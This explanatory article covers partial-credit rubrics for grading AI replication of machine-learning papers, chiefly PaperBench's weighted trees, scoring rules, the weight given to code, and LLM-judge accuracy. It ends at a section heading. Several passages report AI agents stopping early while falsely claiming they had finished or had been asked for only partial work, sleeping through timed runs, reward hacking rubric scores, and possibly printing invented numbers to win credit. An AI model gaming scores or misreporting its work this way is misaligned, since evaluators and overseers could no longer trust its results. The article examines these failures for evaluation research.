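# Partial-credit rubrics for grading machine-learning replication and experiment tasks

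## What a graded rubric is and why replication tasks use one

A graded rubric is a list or tree of weighted requirements that a grader uses to score work that can be partly right. Teachers mark long exam answers this way. Researchers were grading language models this way by 2023, and in 2025 they used rubrics to grade attempts to replicate scientific papers, one of the longest tasks given to these models.

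In a replication task, an agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files on a computer) receives the text of a paper and has to write the code, run the experiments and obtain the results that the paper reports. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave each agent a machine-learning paper with some clarifications from its authors and barred it from looking at the authors' own code. The agent had to submit a repository with one script that regenerates the results on a fresh machine. Rerunning released code is called reproduction instead, and is usually easier.

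### Why not just check the results

Comparing an attempt's numbers with the paper's and giving a pass or a fail is the simplest way to grade it, but this gives no credit for most of the work, because almost all attempts at a task this hard fail. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent set-ups on rebuilding published experiments from 93 papers, in fields from antenna design to robotics. Only 80 of the 930 attempts scored above 90%, the study's threshold for full success, and no agent passed that threshold on 71 of the 93 tasks. The best set-up, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra working through the company's Codex tool, fully succeeded on 13 tasks. Four others, built on Opus 5, Kimi-K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, fully succeeded on seven each, but their average rubric scores ranged from 52.5% down to 40.8%, so the rubric showed differences between agents that a pass count would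 have ranked equal.

These attempts are also slow. They averaged about five and a half hours each, or about 5,000 hours of agent time in total, and pass/fail grading would have reduced the results to 80 passes and 850 failures. Replicating machine-learning papers adds the cost of training models on a GPU. Starace and colleagues allowed each agent 12 hours with one GPU, then up to 12 more to rerun the submission from a clean start. They estimated that one such attempt by OpenAI's o1 cost about 400 US dollars in model fees, plus 66 for grading. At that expense, a grade should provide more information than whether the attempt failed.

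Matching the reported number can also be the wrong test. An agent with a single GPU may have to shrink an experiment that originally ran on far more hardware, and a faithful smaller version can give different figures. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) calls replication "inherently non-verifiable", especially when experiments are scaled down like this.

Partial credit can give nonzero scores to attempts that would get zero under pass/fail grading, though it is fair to ask what those scores measure. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) graded the same attempts both ways. Their agents had to recover a scientific conclusion from raw tissue measurements. Only 47 of 792 attempts (5.9%) reached the right conclusion, but 725 of the 770 with complete rubric scores earned some credit. Passing attempts averaged 72.2%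 on the rubric and failing ones 45.8%.

The correlation between rubric score and passing was only 0.24, partly because a rare yes-or-no outcome cannot correlate very strongly with a smooth score. The partial scores do carry information, since a randomly chosen pass outscored a randomly chosen failure 79% of the time, which is probably a better guide than the correlation. But the average failure still received nearly half the credit, and Diks and colleagues kept the pass rate as their headline score and used the rubric only for diagnosis.

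### Where rubric grading came from

Researchers began using the method with language models in subjects where a program cannot easily check the answer. Sawada, Paleka and colleagues (2023) tried it on proofs and symbolic answers in *ARB*, a collection of advanced problems in science, mathematics and law. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a reference solution and a few handwritten examples, and had it write a ten-point rubric. GPT-4 then graded each answer step by step, awarding partial credit.

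Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) applied the idea to legal work. Harvey, a company that builds AI for lawyers, wrote a separate rubric for each task and gave each requirement points according to its importance. It subtracted points for faults such as invented facts, then divided the total by the positive points available. The company interpreted the result as the percentage of a lawyer-quality product the model had completed. Starace and colleagues cite both projects as precedents for their own rubrics. A replication score can also be read as the percentage of the work completed, but only if the weights are right.

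### From a tree of requirements to one number

Starace and colleagues arrange their requirements as a tree. The root covers the whole task, with a requirement such as "the core contributions of the paper have been reproduced." The branches divide this into contributions, then into experiments and their parts, until each requirement is small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. These smallest requirements are called leaves. Each leaf is one of three types of requirement: that correct code exists, that the code has been run, or that the results match the paper. A judge, usually a language model, marks each leaf 1 if the submission meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

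Every node in the tree carries a weight that sets its importance relative to its siblings, the other nodes under the same parent. If a parent v has children c₁ to cₙ with weights w₁ to wₙ, its score is their weighted average:

S(v) = [w₁·S(c₁) + w₂·S(c₂) + … + wₙ·S(cₙ)] / [w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ]

Repeating this from the leaves upward gives a score for the root between 0 and 1. To find what a single leaf contributes, go the other way. Divide each node's weight by the total for that node and its siblings, which gives its normalised weight, and multiply the normalised weights along the path from the root to the leaf:

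W(leaf) = n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ

Here n₁ is the normalised weight of the first node below the root, and nₖ is that of the leaf. The product of n₁ through nₖ is the leaf's effective weight, W(leaf). Effective weights sum to 1 over all the leaves, so the score for the whole tree is a single weighted sum, S = Σ W(leaf) × mark(leaf). Wu and colleagues define their task score in this form.

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), a test of agents that carry a project from literature review to written paper, shows how small these products of weights get. One group of its requirements concerns earlier work on decoding movement from brain signals. The group makes up 25% of the literature-review stage, the stage makes up 20% of the design-and-planning part, and that part makes up 30% of the total. Multiplied together, these weights make the group worth 1.5% of the final score, so each of its three equally weighted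 items has an effective weight of 0.5%.

When a requirement in a rubric tree is split into ten smaller ones, the ten share the original requirement's weight. In a flat list of equally weighted items, the same split would make the requirement count ten times as much. Readers therefore need the effective weights to work out how much code counts toward the score, since the number of leaves that check code indicates very little.

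### Adding up, or requiring everything

The weighted average is additive, so each leaf that a submission meets adds its effective weight to the score, regardless of results elsewhere in the tree. A submission can therefore make up for missing an important requirement by meeting easier ones, which is called compensation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of models trained on rubric scores, treats compensation as the central weakness of additive scoring.

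Conjunctive scoring removes it by giving credit only if every requirement in a group is met. With marks of 1 and 0, this means multiplying the marks instead of adding them. Harvey now describes BigLaw Bench as a test of short-horizon reasoning, and has moved to conjunctive scoring in its 2026 successor for longer work, the Legal Agent Benchmark, which gives no partial credit. *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (LawNext, 2026) explains that one example task, on a fictional company acquisition, has 57 criteria, and an agent must meet all of them to complete it.

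The same work scores very differently under the two rules. On Vals AI's leaderboard for this benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Argon meets 96.3% of the criteria but completes 27.1% of the tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra meets 94.6% and completes 16.3%. Probability accounts for much of the drop, since an agent that met each of 57 independent criteria 96.3% of the time would complete the task about 12% of the time. Gemini's actual completion rate is higher, presumably in part because failures cluster on the harder tasks.

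Conjunctive scoring, which gives credit only if every requirement is met, becomes harsher as rubrics get longer. PaperBench has 8,316 leaf requirements across 20 papers, or about 416 per paper. An agent that met each of 416 independent requirements 99% of the time would satisfy all of them on roughly one attempt in 65. Scoring a whole replication rubric this way would therefore produce mostly zeros, the problem partial credit was supposed to solve.

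Some rubrics compromise by adding a gate to an additive score. A gate is a condition that cancels or caps the whole score when it fails. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) labels some criteria essential and sets the reward to zero if a response fails one of them, or only partly satisfies two. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), which grades agents on physics research, gives an additive score built from twenty half-point items and a separate verdict on how far the agent met the specific requirements for resolving the research question. A high score cannot improve that verdict. A simple threshold like the 90% line of Wu and colleagues is looser than either approach, because the missing 10% could in principle include the most important finding.

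### Two submissions, several scores

Suppose a paper has ten equally important experiments, and the rubric gives each one a code leaf, an execution leaf and a results leaf. Submission A contains correct code for all ten experiments but has run none of it. Submission B has fully replicated five experiments and has not started the other five.

If code, execution and results are weighted 3:1:1, submission A, which earns full credit for code and none for the other two, scores 3/5, or 0.60. Submission B, which earns half credit in each category, scores 0.50. With equal weights, A falls to 0.33 and B stays at 0.50.

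| Scoring rule | A: all the code, nothing run | B: half the paper replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, weights 3:1:1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Additive, weights 2:1:1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Additive, equal weights | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Results leaves only | 0 | 0.50 |
| Every requirement in the rubric must hold | 0 | 0 |
| Every requirement of an experiment must hold | 0 | 0.50 |

B scores 50% whatever the weights, because it has done half of each requirement type. A's score equals code's share of the total weight, so A outscores B only when that share is more than half. At 3:1:1, writing all the code and stopping earns the same score as completely replicating six of the ten experiments.

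Grouping matters as much as weighting, because two conjunctive rules can rank the same submissions in opposite orders if they group the leaves differently. The rule in the last row of the table gives credit for an experiment only if all three of its leaves pass, and it ranks B first. Grouping the leaves by requirement type instead would mean, for example, that credit for code requires all ten pieces of code. At 3:1:1, A would then keep its 0.60, while B would drop to zero because it has not finished any type.

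B is clearly better for someone who wants to know whether the paper's claims hold up, because it has tested half of them and A has tested none. A is one long run away from finishing if its code is as good as the example stipulates, but a judge who only reads the code cannot be sure that it is. Much of what A has submitted is code files, logs and reports that look like progress whether or not the results are right. Another submission with a subtle bug in every experiment might look the same to the judge and also score 0.60.

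### When the score becomes a reward

A misplaced weight in a rubric misleads readers of a leaderboard, and it can also change the agent if the rubric is used in training. Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used rubric scores, called rubric rewards in this role, to train models in fields with no automatic check of correctness.

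Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the method compares each reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. At an overall pass rate of 5.9%, about 61% of groups of eight attempts would contain only failures, even if every task had the same pass rate. This is a strong practical reason to train on partial credit.

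The division can also make a small difference in scores count as much as a large one, though. If four attempts earn rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the successful one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Rubric scores of 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.34 produce exactly the same advantages. So if nothing else separates the attempts, an extra 0.04 of rubric credit for one more script can reinforce an attempt as strongly as being the only real success in its group.

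That makes reward hacking possible, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for a goal worsens performance on the goal itself. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change in behaviour raises the score under one and lowers it under the other. In their example, a cleaning robot's reward counts each clean room as 1, but a clean attic is really worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3. The robot earns more reward by cleaning the attic and bedroom (reward 2, true value 2.5) than by cleaning only the kitchen (reward 1, true value 3).

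A and B have the same structure. If the trainer wants replicated results but weights the reward 3:1:1, a model that switches from B's behaviour to A's raises its reward from 0.50 to 0.60, even though it goes from replicating half of the paper's results to replicating none.

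## PaperBench: one score from code, execution and results

Code probably accounts for a little more than half of the total weight on PaperBench. Submission A from the example, which has all of the code but no runs, would therefore score slightly higher than submission B, which has fully replicated half of the paper. Starace and colleagues do not state code's share, but the scores they report are detailed enough to estimate it. These scores also show that the first agents earned nearly all of their credit for code.

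### Choosing the papers and writing the rubrics

PaperBench consists of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), all Spotlights or Orals, which are labels the conference gives to a small share of accepted papers. Starace and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter the candidates. They excluded pure theory, papers that mainly present a software framework, and papers whose experiments need several machines, closed models or new data from human participants. They then contacted 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help write a rubric. The benchmark therefore covers research that fits on one machine, which makes grading feasible but leaves out the large training runs behind frontier models.

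Two research engineers drafted each rubric and revised it through several rounds of internal review. One of the paper's authors then checked it and answered questions about the methods and results. These answers went into the clarifications that agents receive with the paper. Some papers also have notes that only the judge sees. Each rubric took many tens of hours to write. Starace and colleagues also tried having models such as o1 write rubrics. The models summarised papers well but could not produce a reliable rubric from start to finish.

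One of the papers presents functional reward encodings, a method for preparing a reinforcement-learning agent for tasks it has not seen. Its rubric shows how finely the trees divide a paper. One branch near the top covers implementing the necessary methods. It narrows to the model architecture, then the encoder-decoder network, then the encoder, and finally a leaf about how the encoder handles its input. To pass, the code must sort each reward into one of 32 bins by rescaling it to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. Someone who knows the paper can check that without understanding the rest of the submission.

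The rubric writers set the weights by hand, based on importance rather than difficulty, so an hour of coding and a week of training runs can count equally. Starace and colleagues accept that many other rubrics for the same paper would be just as valid. Two careful teams that each wrote a rubric could therefore give the same submission quite different scores.

### Running and grading a submission

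Agents never see the rubric, so they have to work out from the paper what needs replicating and cannot fit their work to the grading criteria. They may browse the internet, but each paper has a blacklist of websites that includes the authors' own repository and any other online replications. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for blacklisted addresses and checked the hits by hand. They found violations in 10 of 646 runs and set those scores to zero.

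In PaperBench's own experiments, each agent worked on a machine with one Nvidia A10 GPU and had $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models, since some papers involve calling or fine-tuning one. The benchmark sets no limit on time or computing power, so two groups can report PaperBench scores after giving their agents very different resources.

When an attempt ends, the graders run the submission's required reproduce.sh script on the fresh machine. The run produces a log and any tables and plots the script creates. When grading results, the judge receives only the data files that changed after the script started, so an agent gains nothing by leaving a file of numbers in the repository. A submission with no reproduce.sh gets zero on every execution and results leaf but can still earn full credit for code.

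The judge grades each leaf separately. It can always read the submission's documentation and reproduce.sh, and the leaf's type determines what other evidence the judge receives.

| Type of leaf | Source code | Log of the fresh run | Files the run produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Yes | No | No |
| Execution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Results | No | Yes | Yes |

Starace and colleagues give an example of each type from a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget after an update. The code leaf requires code that generates one model's predictions on a test set and scores them by exact match. The execution leaf requires the script to have evaluated one forecasting method on every model and dataset in a table and recorded its F1 scores, a standard measure of accuracy. The results leaf requires the recorded scores to show that removing one term from the method makes it worse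 on average.

That results leaf checks the direction of an effect but not its size. This partly addresses the worry that a scaled-down experiment gives different numbers, because a smaller experiment can often show the same trend.

A more serious problem is that the judge grades code without a log. If the script crashes on its first line, the submission will probably lose every execution and results leaf, but its score on the code leaves won't change.

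### Why there are three types of requirement

Starace and colleagues considered using only results leaves. This would be the most direct test, since replicating a paper means matching its results. They decided against it because results are hard to match and they wanted scores to rise gradually as agents improve. Execution leaves give partial credit toward a result, and code leaves give partial credit toward execution.

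The scores suggest this worry was justified. PaperBench tested six models with its standard agent, and four of them scored 0.0% on results leaves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.7%. A benchmark made only of results leaves would have been almost useless for comparing these models, although it would have accurately shown how much they could replicate.

Starace and colleagues also considered using code leaves alone, since fully correct code gives the right results when run. They kept execution and results leaves as a check because, in practice, nobody can fully establish that a large codebase is correct by reading it.

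But the same argument applies to the code leaves that PaperBench does include. PaperBench defines a code leaf as a test of whether the source code "appears to contain a correct implementation" of a requirement. If reading code cannot settle whether it is correct, a large part of the score rests on a judgement that the benchmark's creators consider unreliable unless the code is run. The execution and results leaves add evidence about whether the code works, but because scoring is additive, that evidence does not change the code leaves' scores.

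There is still a case for giving some credit to code, since a researcher who had to finish the job would rather start from mostly correct code than from none. It is hard to decide how much credit the code should get compared with a result.

### Counting the leaves

The number of leaves of each type may indicate what PaperBench rewards. Starace and colleagues give the counts for each paper, and these add up to 3,674 code leaves (44%), 4,076 execution leaves (49%) and 566 results leaves (7%). The mix varies greatly between papers.

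| Paper | Code leaves | Execution leaves | Results leaves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) | 126 | 1,815 | 22 | 1,963 |
| Forecasting forgotten examples | 872 | 28 | 21 | 921 |
| Transfer learning for diffusion models | 55 | 46 | 71 | 172 |
| Stochastic interpolants | 58 | 7 | 4 | 69 |
| All 20 papers | 3,674 | 4,076 | 566 | 8,316 |

Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) are trained to satisfy differential equations, and the PINN paper compares many ways of training them. Its rubric has nearly a quarter of all PaperBench leaves and 45% of the execution leaves, presumably because it lists a separate requirement for each training configuration. Without this paper, code leaves would outnumber execution leaves by 3,548 to 2,261.

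The final score is an average over papers, though, so each paper, including the PINN paper, counts for 5% of it. Averaging each paper's mix of leaves instead of pooling them gives 53% code, 33% execution and 14% results, which is double the pooled share for results.

These averages don't show weights, so the 1,815 execution leaves of the PINN paper may make up a very large or very small share of its score. An average leaf in that rubric is worth about 0.05% of the paper's score. In the rubric for stochastic interpolants, a technique for generative models, an average leaf is worth about 1.4%, or 28 times as much.

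The scores also show that the number of leaves of each type is a poor guide to how much that type weighs. In the rubric for a paper on sample-specific masks, a way of adapting image models to new tasks, only 26% of the leaves check code. OpenAI's o1 averaged 45% on this paper when Starace and colleagues kept it working for a full 12 hours, and it earned no credit for results on any paper. If every leaf counted equally, o1 would have needed perfect code and at least 28% of the execution leaves to reach 45%. Across the benchmark it earned 43% of the credit for code and under 5% for execution, so code almost certainly carries far more than 26% of the weight in this rubric.

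### Estimating the weight of code

The overall score is a weighted sum of the scores for code, execution and results, which makes it possible to work backwards to the weights. Let c, e and r be the shares of the total weight that go to each type. In the 12-hour runs, o1 scored 43.3% on code, 4.5% on execution and 0.0% on results, and its overall score was 24.4%:

43.3c + 4.5e + 0.0r = 24.4, where c + e + r = 1

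The true value of c should lie between 51%, which assumes that all the weight outside code belongs to execution, and 56%, which assumes that it all belongs to results. The table repeats this calculation for other agents and for the best attempts by human researchers. BasicAgent and IterativeAgent are two versions of the software that lets a model use tools.

| Model and agent | Code | Execution | Results | Overall | Implied code share |
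|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 21.0 | 57–59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 16.1 | 57% |
| o1, BasicAgent | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 13.2 | 54–68% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 51–56% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 26.0 | 53–60% |
| o3-mini, BasicAgent | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 44–47% |
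| o3-mini, IterativeAgent | 16.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 8.5 | 50–51% |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 | 41.4 | 40–51% |

Most of these ranges fall between 50% and 60%, so a reasonable estimate of code's share is roughly half or a little more. The low figure for o3-mini with BasicAgent could be due to ordinary variation between runs because the scores behind it are so small. The human figure covers only three papers.

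The calculation also treats PaperBench as a single rubric, although the weights differ from paper to paper. If an agent did best on papers that weight code heavily, the calculation would overstate the share. Anyone who needs exact shares can calculate them from the rubrics in OpenAI's public repository, which store a weight for every node.

Readers cannot infer from the scores how the rest of the weight is split between execution and results, because agents earned so little credit for either. The weight on results matters most to someone who wants to know whether a paper's claims hold up.

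Whatever the exact weights, code accounted for at least 91% of o1's overall score with IterativeAgent and at least 96% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's with BasicAgent. Claude scored 21% overall by writing about a third of the required code, by weight, and matching almost none of the results, so its score is easy to misread as a fifth of a replication.

Code accounted for somewhere between 71% and 90% of the human attempts' scores. If code carries 40% to 51% of the weight on those three papers, a submission with perfect code and no runs would score about as well as the best human attempts, or better.

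### Agents that stop early

BasicAgent gives a model a command line, a Python tool, a web browser and a file reader, and lets it work until it ends the run or time runs out. In early trials, some models described a plan but wrote no code, and o1 tended to submit everything in a single message. Starace and colleagues adjusted the instructions to discourage this, but every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet still often stopped early. Some reported that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. Many justified stopping by claiming that the instructions had asked for only a partial replication.

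IterativeAgent removes the model's option to stop and prompts it at every turn to take only the next step toward replicating the paper. These changes raised o1's overall score from 13.2% to 24.4% and o3-mini's from 2.6% to 8.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, perhaps because the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. Starace and colleagues suspect that Claude would have outscored o1 if they had kept BasicAgent's prompts and only removed the option to stop.

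All of the gain that doubled o1's overall score came from code, where it rose from 19.5% to 43.3%, so the doubling does not by itself show a large gain in the ability to replicate research. Its execution score fell from 5.7% to 4.5%, a difference well within the margin of error, and its results score stayed at zero. o3-mini's gain also came from code, where its score more than tripled while its execution score did not change. Claude's code score fell, but its results score was, if anything, slightly higher.

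So the ranking of o1 and Claude depended on which agent wrote more code, and changing the prompt was enough to reverse it. The models weren't trained on the rubric in these experiments and couldn't see it. Extra effort happened to produce more code, which earned a lot of credit on PaperBench.

Keeping an agent running doesn't guarantee that it keeps working, either. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked newer agents to work on tasks for a set length of time and timed them. GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time. But the researchers could classify 158 of its runs from transcripts, and in 14 of those it deliberately slept for part of the run after it appeared to have finished. In another 74, it went back over earlier work. Rechecking may be useful, but hours alone are still a poor measure of effort.

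### Twelve hours, 48 hours and five and a half minutes

To find out how human researchers would do, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. Three people attempted each of four papers, working part-time over four weeks. They used a GPU like the agents' or, in a few cases, a faster one, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. After a week, only the best of the three attempts on each paper continued. One of those ended after 24 hours of work, so the final comparison covers three papers.

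For the comparison, o1 ran for 36 hours with IterativeAgent, and the graders scored snapshots of its work. It started well ahead of the humans, whose scores rose slowly at first, perhaps because they were still reading the paper. Its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after 24 hours. On the three papers, the best human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

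The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because it takes the best of three people but the average of o1's repeated runs. Even so, the two curves have very different shapes. Starace and colleagues conclude that o1 could write a lot of code quickly but could not then work out how to improve its submission.

The scores by type fit this explanation. With 36 hours instead of 12, o1's code score stayed about the same, at 42.4%, while execution rose from 4.5% to 7.4% and results from 0.0% to 1.4%. If anything, o1 seems to have used the extra day on the parts it had neglected. The overall score rose by only 1.6 points, which on its own would suggest that the extra time was almost wasted.

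The clearest sign that agents were not running real experiments is that their scripts finished in an average of 5.5 minutes, although the fresh run could last up to 12 hours. Some machine-learning experiments are that quick, but a script meant to regenerate every result in an ICML paper, including the training runs, would usually need hours. Most of these scripts had probably failed, skipped the training or covered only a small part of the paper.

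Human researchers also found results by far the hardest part. Their best attempts earned 72.4% of the credit for code, 20.4% for execution and 8.9% for results. The agents' zeros look less damning in comparison, since 48 hours with one GPU was evidently not enough for skilled people to match most of the results. The overall human score of 41.4% also greatly overstates how much of a paper they replicated.

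### Dependencies and loopholes

PaperBench's rubrics record dependencies between requirements only roughly, by placing each requirement after the siblings it depends on. A node about results comes after the node about the method that produces them, but the tree doesn't show exactly which earlier requirements a result needs. Starace and colleagues suggest that future rubrics could use a dependency graph that explicitly links each requirement to the ones it relies on.

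PaperBench does not give a scoring rule for such a graph. The obvious rule would give credit for a result only if the code and execution behind it had also passed. This would withhold credit for results from a submission that reports the right numbers without a correct implementation, which the present rubric can reward. Submission A would still keep all of its credit for code that never ran, because code does not depend on results. Changing that would require a link in the other direction, so that a failed run could reduce the credit for code. Such a link would bring back some of the harshness that partial credit was meant to avoid.

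Starace and colleagues also warn that they cannot rule out loopholes in their rubrics, which have hundreds of nodes each. An agent might find ways to score better than its work deserves, or might deliberately do worse than it could. They leave it to others to test how well agents can do either and how inclined they are to try.

The fresh run protects against numbers that an agent saved in advance, but a script could still print invented numbers while it runs. The judge would grade the results leaves on that new output without seeing the source code. The code and execution leaves would probably fail, since the judge does read the source for those. Additive scoring would still give the agent credit for the results, while a dependency graph would remove it.

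### Scores since 2025

The models in the original study are long out of date, and comparable scores for newer ones are scarce. The most recent full-rubric scores come from Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, whose study of timekeeping included three PaperBench papers among its 222 tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 40.1%, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 averaged 35.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 31.8%.

These scores are much higher than the best of 2025, even though the study asked the agents to work for between five minutes and 3.3 hours, while Starace and colleagues allowed 12 hours. GPT-6 Astra's average is also close to the 41.4% of the best human attempts, but the judge, hardware and time allowed were different, so this doesn't show that the two are equal.

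The order of the three models means very little. Each made nine attempts, three per paper, but only four of GPT-6 Astra's have a score, against seven for Fable 5.1 and all nine for GPT-5.6 Sol. PaperBench scores also vary a lot between attempts at the same paper. In the original study, o3-mini scored 68%, 54% and 14% on three attempts at one paper. With only four scored attempts, one lucky attempt could raise the average by ten points or more.

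Ofengenden and Andriushchenko do not break the scores down by type of requirement. If code still carries at least half the weight, an agent could in principle reach any of these averages without running anything.

Some evidence suggests that the newer agents do run experiments. The fresh run had a four-hour limit on an H100, a much faster GPU than the A10, and 6 of the 19 scripts were still running when time ran out. In 2025 the average script finished in 5.5 minutes. The limit may also have lowered these agents' scores for execution and results, because PaperBench now tells agents that their script can run for up to seven days, but the judge graded only what each script had produced within four hours.

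In August 2026 the technology news site The Decoder reported that Alibaba's own tables give its Qwen3.8-Max model 93 on PaperBench, the highest score in the company's comparison with other leading models. On the full rubric, this would mean meeting more than four-fifths of the execution and results requirements by weight, as well as nearly all of those for code. That would be a very large improvement over scores in the thirties and forties, even allowing for more time and a different judge. PaperBench also has a variant that grades only code, on which a model could score 93 with code that doesn't run. Alibaba's score can't be fairly compared with the others without knowing which version, judge and time limit were used.

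Alibaba still reports PaperBench results. OpenAI, which created the benchmark, was still using it in December 2025 as one of its tests of whether a model could speed up AI research, a risk category it calls AI Self-Improvement. By then it was running only the 10 of the 20 papers that need less than 10 gigabytes of external data, and it did not let the models browse the internet. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 put the model one percentage point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its best performer at the time. Its card for GPT-5.2-Codex soon afterwards reported that the new model had beaten both.

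OpenAI may since have dropped PaperBench, at least for some models. Its May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant has a section on AI Self-Improvement, but the table of contents lists no PaperBench subsection. This is weak evidence, since a fast everyday model may get a shorter assessment than a flagship. OpenAI still uses the risk category. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in that family below the "High" threshold for self-improvement, which OpenAI had earlier defined as matching a capable mid-career research engineer.

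## How accurately automated judges grade rubric requirements

Starace and colleagues compared the marks of PaperBench's judge with human marks on attempts at five papers. The judge was least accurate on code requirements, where agents earned nearly all of their credit. Some newer judges agree closely with experts, but two capable judges can give the same submission very different grades.

### How SimpleJudge marks a leaf

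SimpleJudge, which Starace and colleagues built for PaperBench, grades each leaf requirement separately. For each one, the judge model receives the paper, its authors' clarifications, the requirement, some neighbouring requirements for context and files from the submission. It describes what a correct solution should look like, compares the files with that description and explains its decision. A second model, GPT-4o, then converts the written answer into a 1 or a 0.

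Many submissions are too long for the model to read at once. SimpleJudge first keeps only source code, documentation and configuration files. If these still don't fit, it ranks them by relevance to the leaf and reads up to ten. The ranking uses only file names and folder structure, so the judge could miss a correct implementation in a file with an unhelpful name.

When grading results leaves, the judge reads only text files, such as CSV tables, so it would not see a result saved only as an image of a plot.

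Grading each requirement separately keeps each decision small, but the judge never assesses the submission as a whole. It could pass two functions that each look right but don't work together.

### Measuring the judge against people

To find out how often SimpleJudge is right, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, a set of partial replications of four PaperBench papers and one paper from the benchmark's development set. They wrote some replications from scratch and made others by modifying the original authors' code. They graded every leaf by hand and treated those grades as the correct answers.

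Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of leaves the judge passed that the human graders also passed. Recall is the share of leaves the human graders passed that the judge also passed.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge that agreed with the human graders on every leaf would have an F1 score of 1, and one that marked leaves at random scored 0.49. The table gives the scores for five OpenAI models and the average cost of grading one submission.

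| Judge model | All leaves | Code | Execution | Results | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini, which was almost as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost.

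### Weakest on code

With o3-mini as the judge, F1 is 0.94 on results requirements, 0.82 on execution and 0.72 on code. Agents earned almost no credit for results, so the requirements that o3-mini graded most accurately had very little effect on the 2025 scores.

This ordering makes sense. For a results leaf, the judge usually has to compare some numbers with a claim, and if the submission has no results, the judge only has to notice that they are missing. Grading a code leaf means deciding whether an implementation is correct without being able to run it.

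Starace and colleagues consider 0.72 acceptable for tracking progress on code. Whether it is depends on the direction of the errors, which F1 does not show. Suppose a submission has 100 equally weighted code leaves and deserves to pass 50 of them. Three judges with very different habits could all have an F1 of 0.72:

| Judge's errors | Correct passes | Wrong passes | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|
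| Equally often too lenient and too strict | 36 | 14 | 50% |
| Always too lenient | 50 | 39 | 89% |
| Always too strict | 28 | 0 | 28% |

The first judge marks 28 leaves wrongly but still gives the right total. Across JudgeEval, o3-mini's precision and recall were both 0.83, which suggests its errors roughly cancelled out. Starace and colleagues do not give separate figures for code.

o3-mini with BasicAgent earned only 5.1% of the credit for code, so the judge cannot have passed much more than 5% of the requirements whose code was missing or plainly wrong in its submissions. False passes are more likely when a submission contains a lot of plausible code, as submission A above does. The judge may be good at recognising an empty repository but much worse at telling working code from code with a subtle bug.

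### What JudgeEval leaves untested

Five papers are a small sample, even though some of the rubrics have hundreds of leaves. Errors within a submission are also likely to be related, since one mistake about a central function may lead a judge to grade dozens of leaves wrongly. The gap between o1 and o3-mini on code could easily be noise, as Starace and colleagues acknowledge.

The attempts may also differ from what the judge normally grades. Code adapted from the authors' own repository probably contains different mistakes from code that an agent wrote after reading the paper. And JudgeEval has no adversarial submissions, which are written to win undeserved credit. That omission is important if the score becomes a training reward, because a model can learn to exploit a judge's consistent errors.

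JudgeEval also treats the human grades as perfect, although experts disagree with each other. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), a benchmark for research plans, two annotators gave the same answer to 88.4% of yes-or-no rubric questions. Agreement was weaker in *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), where two people's ratings of agents' work writing code to convert neuroscience data into a common form had a correlation of 0.607. If PaperBench's graders would disagree as often, some of the judge's apparent errors are differences of opinion.

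### The cost of grading, and a shortcut

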